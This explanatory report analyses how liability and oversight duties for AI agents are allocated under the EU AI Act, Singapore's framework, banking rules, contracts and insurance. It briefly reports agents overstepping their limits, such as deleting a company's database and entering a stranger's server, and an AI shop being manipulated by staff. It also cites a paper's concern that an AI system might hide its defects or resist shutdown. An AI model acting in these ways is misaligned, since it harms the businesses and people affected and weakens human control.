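Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also give firms that build on a model enough information for a "good understanding" of what it can and can't do.

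The Act places further duties on developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could spread across the EU market. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

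A voluntary code of practice sets out the details and names four risks that every developer in this group must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) think the code suits agents better than most of the Act does, because developers must also test their models with tools attached. They find it much less helpful when an agent drifts into bad strategies over a long task. The code also gives job applicants little protection. When the model marks down people with career breaks, the strictest duties apply only if the problem is large enough to count as systemic.

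Suppose the software firm trains the model further on past hiring decisions. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the firm becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a recruitment firm would use. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that below this threshold, perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, even though new training data can bring new biases. This gap matters less for the recruitment agent, which the firm has to document anyway, than for products that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

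### The provider of a high-risk system

An AI system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. A listed system can be exempt if it only does minor preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, which includes ranking applicants.

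The software firm must therefore do the following before it sells the agent:

- identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep managing them for as long as the agent is in use
- check that its training and test data are suitable
- build in automatic logs and the means for a person to oversee the agent
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- write instructions for use that state the agent's limits
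- assess whether the agent meets all these requirements, which for recruitment the firm may do itself

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that some of these duties work for agents. An accuracy requirement needs a correct answer to measure against, and there is no single correct ranking of 2,000 applicants. The risk management duty is more flexible because it continues after the sale. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and a provider can't eliminate through design the risks from whatever an employer later connects to the agent.

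Most of the agents that have caused trouble so far are outside these rules. Annex III does not list paying invoices or editing a company's code, so neither the invoice assistant nor the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would normally be high-risk.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because people can use them for almost anything. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable.

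### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

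Systems already on the market by then are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The software firm could even keep selling new copies of an unchanged agent under this exemption. But few products built on language models stay unchanged for long, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

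### The employer as deployer

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions for use, assign people to oversee the agent, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the agent and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk, it must stop using the agent and tell the provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the agent. Applicants must also be told that an AI system is helping to decide about them, and a rejected applicant can ask what part it played.

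Gardhouse and colleagues find it "concerning" that the Act requires so little of deployers, because deployers decide which tools an agent can use, what permissions it has and where it works. The only deployer duties they find that relate to how well an agent performs its task are monitoring and keeping logs. If the recruitment agent's instructions don't cover permissions, the employer could connect it to the whole personnel database without clearly breaking Article 26.

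### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build some oversight measures into the product and can leave others to the deployer if it specifies them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system.

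Article 26 then makes the deployer responsible for the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online version of the official text, says that overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the recruitment agent, the software firm would build a screen that shows each application beside its ranking, with a button to overrule the ranking. The employer would choose a recruiter, train her and give her the authority to use the button.

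The law is less specific about time. If the agent recommends rejecting 1,800 of 2,000 applicants, the recruiter would need 60 hours to read each of those applications for two minutes. "Necessary support" could reasonably include those hours, but the Act sets no minimum, and the employer is free to organise its own staff.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act's provision on automation bias. They argue that it requires only awareness of the bias, when it might have regulated the risk itself. They also object that this duty falls mainly on the provider, although the bias depends on the working conditions a deployer creates as well as on the product's design. And they think the duty will be hard to enforce, because if the recruiter accepts a bad ranking, an authority can't easily tell whether she was biased or agreed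 with it.

In the Pakistani trial, doctors trained in AI still did worse when its advice was wrong, which supports Laux and Ruschemeier's first point. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the result. A standard could require employers to test their recruiters with planted errors, so that inspectors could check the testing instead of having to judge a recruiter's state of mind.

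The Omnibus weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule on trained overseers for high-risk systems remains, but only the weaker duty covers the clerk who approves the invoice assistant's payments.

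### When the employer becomes a provider

Article 25 can turn a deployer, distributor or other party into the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. This happens if it does any of the following:

- *Rebranding*: it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can leave the duties with the original provider.
- *Substantial modification*: it makes a change that the original assessment didn't foresee, and the change affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The system must still be high-risk afterwards.
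- *Changed purpose*: it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

The employer in the example might widen its use of AI in several ways, and some of them are easier to classify than others.

| What the employer does | Its likely role |
|---|---|
| Uses the ranking agent as instructed | Deployer |
| Flips a switch in the product so that rejections go out without review, against the instructions | Deployer in breach of Article 26 |
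| Writes software to get round a review step that the product enforces | Probably a provider, through substantial modification |
| Gives the ranking agent staff records and asks whom to make redundant | Unclear |
| Takes an agent sold only for booking interviews and has it rank applicants | Provider, through changed purpose |

Sending out rejections without review may also break the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, whichever role the employer has under the AI Act.

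The redundancy case is unclear. The rule on changed purpose doesn't apply because the agent was already high-risk. The rule on substantial modification might apply, but only if giving the same agent different documents counts as changing the system. If it doesn't, the employer is still only a deployer that ignored the instructions. An employer that turned a booking tool into a ranking tool would then have far more duties than one that used a ranking tool to choose whom to dismiss, although dismissal usually harms a person more than a rejected application. A sensible authority would consider whether anyone had assessed the agent for the new use, which nobody had done in this case.

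### Who holds the information

An employer that becomes a provider has to assess a system it didn't build. The Omnibus is meant to help by specifying what the original provider must give the employer: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. An original provider that withholds these can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

But the original provider owes nothing if it "clearly specified" that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. The maker of the booking agent would have good reason to say so. The exemption is fair to the maker, which never agreed to support a ranking tool, and it should deter careful employers. But an employer that goes ahead anyway has all the duties of a provider without the documents, which leaves applicants worse protected than before.

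Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gap between what developers and deployers know, because some risks appear only once a model has particular tools in a particular setting. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Staff there had found ways to manipulate it that the researchers couldn't have anticipated.

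The table applies this analysis to the recruitment agent.

| Information | Who has it | Who needs it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads CVs in some languages poorly | Developer | Software firm | Enough for a "good understanding", plus a written agreement on what the developer will supply |
| The agent favours long applications | Software firm | Employer | A statement of known limits in the instructions |
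| The employer has connected the agent to personnel files | Employer | Software firm | Perhaps nothing, unless the employer notices a risk |
| The recruiter overrules almost no rankings | Employer | Software firm and developer | Nothing specific |

The first row looks well covered, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a developer could meet the "good understanding" test with a few general caveats, and that the Act gives firms little means to demand more. The written agreement is more useful to a firm with bargaining power, while a small recruitment company buying access to a leading model will probably have to accept whatever the developer offers.

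Even a willing supplier can't tell the organisation that runs a system about every risk. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from that organisation. A supplier may keep it confidential, may not know about it, or may have built a part that is safe alone and becomes risky only when combined with somebody else's. Disclosure rules help with the first. The other two require somebody to test the finished system where it will be used. For a system that is already high-risk, the Act gives most of the testing to a provider who may never see the system in use there.

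### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore took a more direct approach to agents. The MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a notice from the country's digital ministry, announced a guide for organisations that deploy them. IMDA, the agency behind the class-booking case, wrote the guide. It covers four areas:

- assessing the risks in advance and limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
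- making people accountable by defining significant checkpoints where a person must approve
- applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as tests and lists of approved services
- giving users the information and training to use the agent responsibly

The framework therefore starts with the layers that the AI Act mostly leaves to the instructions for use. Under it, the employer would let the recruitment agent read applications for open jobs but not the personnel database. A person would have to approve a batch of rejections before it went out, but the agent could book a meeting room without approval.

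In the guide, IMDA also recognises that checkpoints can fail. It warns of automation bias towards systems that have been reliable in the past, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore agentic AI framework*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May update added case studies from companies and more on automation bias, third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

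Unlike the high-risk rules in the AI Act, the guide applies to any organisation in Singapore that deploys an agent, including one that pays invoices or edits code. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, even if they bought them from somebody else. The guide gives companies better advice about agents than the AI Act does, but a careless company can ignore it until something goes wrong.

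### Banks and the models they buy

Banking regulators have dealt with bought-in technology for much longer, and their basic rule is that a bank can't pass its responsibility to a supplier. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms that use outside technology services remain "fully responsible" at all times for meeting their legal obligations. If such a service supports a critical function, the contract must give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm must have an exit plan.

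The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has guidance specifically on models, in force since May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital needs with their own models. If such a bank buys a model to score loan applications, it has to satisfy itself that the supplier tested the model to the bank's standards, and check that the supplier's data and assumptions suit the bank's customers. It must then monitor the model using its own results, such as how many borrowers with a given score repay.

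An employer under Article 26 can rely on the provider's assessment much more than the banking approach allows. The banking approach places testing where the model will be used, which deals with risks that no supplier could have disclosed. But while a bank can compare a loan score with repayments, it has no such record for most of what an agent does. A small bank is also unlikely to be able to audit the developer of a leading model.

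UK rules go further by making named senior managers answerable for parts of the business. Reed and colleagues question whether this will keep working, because it assumes that people can foresee and control the risks. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the Financial Conduct Authority, which warned that regulators may struggle to find a person who is responsible in practice for an AI system's decision. Reed and colleagues would therefore extend regulation to the firm's suppliers. A customer could still complain to the bank, and the regulator could act against the developer when the bank has done all it reasonably could.

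### What compliance proves in a damages claim

Suppose a 58-year-old applicant believes the recruitment agent rejected her because of her age. The AI Act doesn't give her a right to compensation. An authority could fine the software firm or the employer for breaking the Act, but she would receive none of the money. To get damages, she would have to sue under discrimination law or another law that provides for them.

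A breach of the Act could still help her case. If the employer let an untrained recruiter oversee the agent, that is evidence of carelessness. In some countries, the breach may itself be grounds for liability. German law, for example, makes a party liable for culpably breaching a statute meant to protect people like the claimant, though lawyers disagree about which parts of the AI Act qualify. For physical injuries, a breach can also lead a court to presume that the product was defective under the Product Liability Directive. But she can't rely on a duty that didn't yet apply, so the Omnibus also delayed this help until at least December 2027.

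Compliance with safety rules is useful evidence for a defendant but rarely a complete defence. The rules usually set a minimum, and a court can decide that a reasonable company would have done more. In the United States, under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, complying with a statute doesn't rule out negligence.

A provider that follows an official EU technical standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it has met the matching requirements of the AI Act, but a civil court doesn't have to assume that the provider took enough care. The preamble to the Omnibus states that following the code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't create this presumption, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that it does. Developers can only rely on the code to help show that they comply.

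A document's value as evidence also depends on what somebody tested. The software firm's assessment might show that the agent treated older and younger applicants alike for customer-support jobs. That would help the firm if the applicant wanted such a job, but it would help the employer very little if it had started using the agent to fill management posts. Similarly, a training certificate shows that the recruiter had heard of automation bias, but not that she had time to read the applications.

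If the logs show that she approved all 1,800 rejections in an hour, she spent an average of two seconds on each, and the employer will find it hard to argue that a person made the decision.

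## Prevention costs, contracts and insurance

Giving the recruiter time to read those 1,800 applications would cost the employer about 60 hours of her pay. Nearly every precaution costs money, and no company can take them all. Economists who study the law ask whether a precaution is worth its cost and which party can take it most cheaply. Companies use contracts and insurance to shift the remaining losses among themselves.

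### The Hand rule and the least-cost avoider

In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo. The employee who should have been on board had gone ashore the day before. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that carelessness depends on the probability of an accident, the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it. Under the *Hand rule*, a party should take a precaution if

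cost of the precaution < expected loss that it removes

The expected loss is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a developer's model runs agents at many companies. Each deployment has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of 1 million euros, so the expected annual loss is 20,000 euros. A deployer can cut this risk by 90% by restricting its agent's permissions, which costs 2,000 euros. The developer can cut the risk by the same percentage at every deployment by retraining the model, which costs 5 million euros in total. Either precaution alone removes 18,000 euros of expected annual loss per deployment.

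The table adds the cost of the precautions to the expected loss that remains, in euros per deployment.

| Who acts | 10,000 deployments | 1,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Deployers only | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Developer only | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Both | 2,700 | 7,200 |

With 10,000 deployments, retraining costs 500 euros each and leaves an expected loss of 2,000. A deployer that also restricted its agent's permissions would remove another 1,800 euros of loss at a cost of 2,000, so the second precaution isn't worth adding. With 1,000 deployments, retraining costs 5,000 euros each, and the deployers should act alone. The two options cost the same at 2,500 deployments. (If the two precautions tend to miss the same cases, the second adds even less.)

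This count should include only deployments where an error can do damage. If 9,000 of the 10,000 companies use the model for summaries that nobody acts on, retraining protects only the other 1,000, and restricting permissions is again cheaper.

The Hand rule doesn't determine which party should act. With 1,000 deployments and no precautions in place, retraining costs the developer 5,000 euros and removes 18,000 euros of expected loss, so the developer fails the rule if it does nothing, and so does each deployer. A court that judged them separately could call both careless, although it would be wasteful for both to act. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi compared the parties and argued for placing the loss on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

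The Business Standard's *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?*, an opinion piece first published on Bloomberg, uses this test to argue against making developers liable for most harms. It compares an email company whose customers plan a bank robbery with a zoo that leaves a lion's cage unlocked. Only the zoo could have prevented the harm cheaply. The piece likens a language model to email because it has so many uses that liability for all of them would probably bankrupt its developer. It accepts that partial liability might make sense where a simple fix exists.

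The email comparison, like Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, fits misuse better than it fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. A model's many uses can also strengthen the case for developer liability, because a developer with 10,000 risky deployments can spread the cost of a fix across all of them.

The piece attributes the least-cost test to the Coase theorem, but the theorem is a different claim. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who could bargain without cost would reach the cheapest solution wherever the law placed the loss. Each of the 10,000 deployers would rather pay the developer 500 euros for retraining than spend 2,000 on its own precautions. But the law's choice of who pays still matters, because thousands of companies can't easily negotiate together and people who might be injured don't take part at all.

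### When a party can't pay or doesn't know the risk

A company can't lose more than it has, so a 2% chance of a ruinous claim costs a deployer with 50,000 euros in assets only 1,000 euros on average. Restricting permissions would cost it 2,000 euros and save it 900 on average, so it has no financial reason to restrict them, even though others would avoid 18,000 euros of expected loss. In this example, the same is true of any deployer with less than about 111,000 euros in assets.

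If most of the 1,000 deployers are this small, making them liable will prevent few losses. Making the developer liable would work better, even though retraining is the more expensive precaution. The developer might also protect itself more cheaply by refusing to sell to any deployer that doesn't restrict its agent's permissions.

The argument reverses if the developer lacks money. A start-up with 3 million euros can't pay for 5 million euros of retraining, however many customers it has. If victims can sue only the start-up, they will recover little and nobody will have taken precautions. Deployers that can pay should then be liable, because each can still cut its own risk for 2,000 euros.

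Missing information has a similar effect. A deployer that believes the chance of harm is 0.1% expects to save only 900 euros by restricting permissions, so it will skip the precaution. The precaution seems worthwhile only if the deployer believes the chance is above roughly 0.22%. If the developer has measured the risk at 2% and told nobody, it has a weak case for making the deployer bear the loss, because telling customers would have cost very little. But the developer may not know that an error costs 1 million euros at one company and 500 at another, so it can't easily tell whether retraining is worthwhile.

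### Developers' terms

Developers' standard terms leave most losses with the customer, even when the developer could have prevented them more cheaply. A contract could instead assign each loss to the party best able to prevent it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that buy access to its models. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must decide whether outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise that outputs are accurate. Neither side owes the other for lost profits or lost data, and each side's liability for anything else is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. As far as the law allows, these limits apply even to harm that a party caused by negligence and could have foreseen.

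The same contract contains two *indemnities*, which are promises to cover the other side's losses when an outsider makes a claim. Anthropic covers a customer if an outsider alleges that authorised paid use of the service, or its output, infringed intellectual property. The customer covers Anthropic for claims about data the customer supplied or about use that broke Anthropic's usage policy. The liability cap doesn't apply to either promise.

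Suppose the firm that makes the invoice assistant buys 30,000 euros of model access a year on such terms. A change to the model makes it misread decimal points, and the firm has to compensate its customers for 800,000 euros of wrong payments. The firm could recover at most 30,000 euros from the developer, even if the developer had been careless. The indemnity wouldn't help, because nobody is alleging intellectual property infringement.

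Private users get less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. They can do this with a paragraph of text, but they can confirm an action before it takes effect only if the product pauses for approval.

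The consumer indemnity is also wider than the commercial one. A business customer covers Anthropic only for claims about the customer's own data or forbidden uses, while a consumer promises to cover losses arising from any use of the service or its actions. Consumers have therefore promised to pay for more of what an agent does, although they are the least able to predict it. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all of the disclaimers and limits in its consumer terms.

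The Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood in April 2026. It found that none of the four companies accepted any of the duties that a human agent owes, such as loyalty and care. All four left the user with the risk of relying on the product, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. The table shows the caps given in that comparison and in Anthropic's own terms.

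| Terms | Most the developer would owe a customer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or 100 dollars, whichever is greater |
| Google, consumer | 12 months' fees or 200 dollars, whichever is greater |
| xAI, consumer | Fees paid or 100 dollars, whichever is greater |

A cap of this kind would cover the journalist's 31-dollar eggs but not the Davos sponsorship that an agent agreed to for 24,000 Swiss francs.

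OpenAI and xAI go further in their contracts with business customers, which state that neither side is the other's legal agent. xAI's consumer terms also prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect people's safety, legal rights or well-being. A user who lets Grok make such a decision breaks the contract even if nothing goes wrong. Loyal Agents points out that a company building a product on one of these models can still promise its own customers more than the developer does, and proposes that companies voluntarily accept defined duties.

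Some business terms also make customers give up claims in advance. OpenAI's ChatGPT Business Hub gives companies data about how their websites appear in ChatGPT. According to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*, lawyers thought the November 2026 terms might restrict unrelated claims, including copyright claims from before a company signed up. OpenAI said it had not intended this and revised the terms the same day Digiday asked about them. The narrower release still covers claims that arise from a company's "Business Agent", a chatbot that represents the business and is the product most likely to give its customers a wrong answer.

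### What a cap does to prevention

A liability cap can remove a developer's reason to take the cheapest precaution. In the example with 10,000 deployments, suppose each customer pays 3,000 euros a year and liability is capped at that sum. The developer expects to pay 2% of 3,000 euros, or 60 euros, per deployment, which is 600,000 euros in total. Retraining would save it 540,000 euros but cost 5 million. If there were no cap and the developer had to cover every loss, retraining would save it 180 million euros.

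The deployers will then probably protect themselves. Their protection and the remaining losses cost 40 million euros in total, while retraining would have brought the total down to 25 million. The developer may still retrain the model if customers will pay more for a safer one. But customers must be able to tell which model is safer, and few can measure a 2% risk themselves.

There is a reasonable case for liability caps. A developer that charges 3,000 euros and faces claims for 1 million has to raise its prices, so a customer that only wants summaries would pay for the risks of a customer that lets an agent move money. The second customer knows what it has at stake and can limit the agent's permissions. With 1,000 deployments, a cap rightly leaves the loss with the customer. But a standard cap applies equally when the developer could prevent the harm at lower cost.

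Developers can also use contracts to require precautions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes changes, effective from 12 November 2026, that clarify its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance and add controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the policy requires human oversight of decisions with a high impact on people's rights and well-being. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also binds the people who use a customer's product.

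Breaking the policy can be expensive because it triggers the customer's uncapped indemnity. If a lender using Claude skipped the required oversight and a rejected borrower sued Anthropic, the lender might have to pay Anthropic's legal costs and any damages. This gives the lender a reason to arrange human review, which it can do more cheaply than Anthropic can. The contract doesn't guarantee that the review is useful, since an overloaded employee who approves decisions with little scrutiny might satisfy its wording.

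### Meta's "solely responsible" clause

Dickinson Wright contrasted the Hawley and Murphy bill, which would make companies responsible for their agents, with an unnamed provider's new terms, under which business customers would be "solely responsible" for mistakes made by the provider's AI. The provider is almost certainly Meta, because National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the same wording from Meta's update. Under that update, customers would also "assume any and all risks" of AI features and the content they produce.

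Meta had scheduled the update containing that clause for 30 October 2026 and then for 20 November, but Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that Meta had put the new terms on hold. Much of the public criticism had concerned Meta's right to collect data from customers' websites, so the pause doesn't show that Meta had changed its mind about AI errors.

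The clause would have been hardest to justify for advertising. Before the pause, Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that agencies had complained that Meta's automated advertising tools added links, translations and AI-generated images they had never opted into. One agency, Exverus, withdrew live advertisements. An advertiser can't easily prevent an edit it doesn't know about, but Meta could ask before making one. Under the least-cost test, Meta should bear the loss from these edits.

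Most business customers could not have negotiated the clause either. According to National Law Review, a business that disagreed was supposed to stop using Meta's products commercially, and it could opt out only of the arbitration clause. Meta's separate terms for business chatbots also require businesses to indemnify Meta. If a business's chatbot misstated a refund policy on WhatsApp, the business could face a claim from its customer and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

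Meta has used similar language in the terms of Moltbook, its social network for AI agents. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the terms make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. This is easier to defend than the advertising clause if the user chose the agent and set its permissions, because Moltbook only hosts the agent's posts.

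### A duty to check, with no record of the check

Contracts for AI coding tools can fail to reflect how the products work. The researcher Christoph Treude read 14 policy documents for nine such tools. The providers gave users rights to the code and made them responsible for its correctness, however much of the work an agent had done alone.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared terms like these with what the products do. They collected 121 items, including product documentation for four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then followed a code change through nine steps, from assignment to release. At each step they recorded who could act, who had to check, who bore the consequences and what record remained.

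The clearest mismatch between a provider's terms and its documentation concerns Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. According to its documentation, however, the product can evaluate a suggestion itself and record the result as an approval if the risk is below a threshold set earlier. The user then remains responsible for a judgement that Cursor's software made.

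The four tools also differed in what they required before a change could join the shared code. Two required a person to act, one allowed an agent to approve low-risk changes, and one only recommended a check. A customer that switches tools may therefore lose a safeguard while its contractual duty stays much the same.

Farrag and Saber found no record in the documented products that would show whether a user had done the checks the terms require. An approval shows that an authorized person pressed a button, but not what they read or understood. After a failure, the provider can rely on the user's contractual duty to check, and a careful user may have little evidence of having met it.

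The study covers what companies publish, so it can't show how developers use these tools or how often missing records cause disputes. Claims that something is absent from a large set of documents are also easy to get wrong. Other readers tested eight such claims and refuted five. The claim about missing records comes from the revised version, which has not yet gone through peer review.

### Why these contracts don't bind an injured outsider

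Like Company Y's terms with Alice, a contract moves losses only between the parties who agreed to it. A cap between a developer and a deployer therefore doesn't limit what an outsider can claim from either. (Statutes may also override some limits between the parties themselves.)

Suppose an agent causes 1 million euros of damage to a stranger, and a court holds the developer and the deployer each liable for the full amount. If the stranger collects from the deployer, and the contract caps the developer's liability at 3,000 euros, the deployer can recover no more than that from the developer, even if the developer was mostly at fault. If the stranger collects from the developer instead, and the deployer promised a broad indemnity, the developer can claim the full amount from the deployer. But if the deployer has only 50,000 euros, the developer bears the remaining 950,000.

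The deployer's customers are also not parties to its contract with the developer. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) warns businesses not to assume that a technology supplier will take responsibility for wrong output. The firm recommends realistic promises to customers, suitable requirements for human review and carefully drafted limits on liability. Those limits can protect the deployer from claims by customers who accepted them, but not from claims by a supplier who goes unpaid or a stranger whose server an agent enters.

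### Insurance

An insurer takes on the risk of a large loss in return for a smaller, guaranteed payment. If it charges 25% more than the expected loss, insuring the example deployment costs 25,000 euros a year without protection and 2,500 with restricted permissions. The deployer would save 22,500 euros on its premium by spending 2,000 on restricting permissions, so insurance can encourage prevention.

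This works only if the insurer can check the agent's permissions. If the insurer charges everyone 25,000 euros, a deployer gains little from being careful, because the insurer pays for the loss anyway. A legal duty to carry insurance could also solve the problem of the deployer with 50,000 euros, because its premium would be based on the full risk instead of the part it could afford to lose.

AI systems are difficult to insure partly because so many of them share the same model. Suppose 10,000 deployments each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs the insurer 1 million euros. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about 200 losses a year, and rarely more than 230, so it can plan to pay around 200 million euros. If a faulty update instead makes them all fail in the same year, the average annual cost is still 200 million euros, but the insurer pays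 nothing in most years and 10 billion euros in a bad one, which few insurers could survive.

Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the probabilities. Older policies often don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders are unsure whether it is covered. Some insurers have responded by excluding it. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. For policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to claims from almost any use of AI.

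The effect on a deployer depends on which policy it holds. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so it would not normally have paid for the invoice assistant's mistakes even without an exclusion. An exclusion in a professional liability policy could matter more, for instance to a consultancy whose report contains invented research.

Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The start-up AIUC links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard. Both approaches give the insurer some of the information it needs to charge careful customers less. But a policy based on declining performance might not cover errors that were expected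 from the start, such as the one invoice in a thousand that the invoice assistant was expected to misread.

### Paying afterwards and preventing beforehand

Damages, indemnities and insurance all transfer money after a harm. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that this doesn't deter the AI system that acts, because unlike an employee it has no career to lose. The paper accepts that liability gives organisations a reason to be careful, but argues that unless they put controls in place before the system acts, liability matters mainly in the investigation afterwards.

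The paper warns that giving AI systems something to lose could make them harder to control, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might hide its defects or resist being shut down. It proposes instead that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one that approves and audits it. A coding product that approves its own agent's changes would break this rule unless something independent also checked them.

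The Hand rule partly answers the objection, because a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to spend money preventing it. In the example, a well-funded deployer that faces the full loss will restrict its agent's permissions before anything happens. But the deployer loses that reason if it has too few assets, doesn't know the risk or pays the same insurance premium whatever it does. A contractual cap on its liability can also remove the developer's reason to prevent harm. In those cases, a regulator that wants the precaution taken has to require it directly.

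Some harms are also too large or too permanent for compensation to repair. An insurance payout or indemnity does not itself restore a patient's health, and a company that loses its only copy of its records may close before a court awards it anything. The invoice company's 500-euro payment cap blocks a larger payment as soon as the assistant requests it, whether or not anybody could later sue. The threat of a lawsuit helps only if it persuades the company to set that cap in advance.
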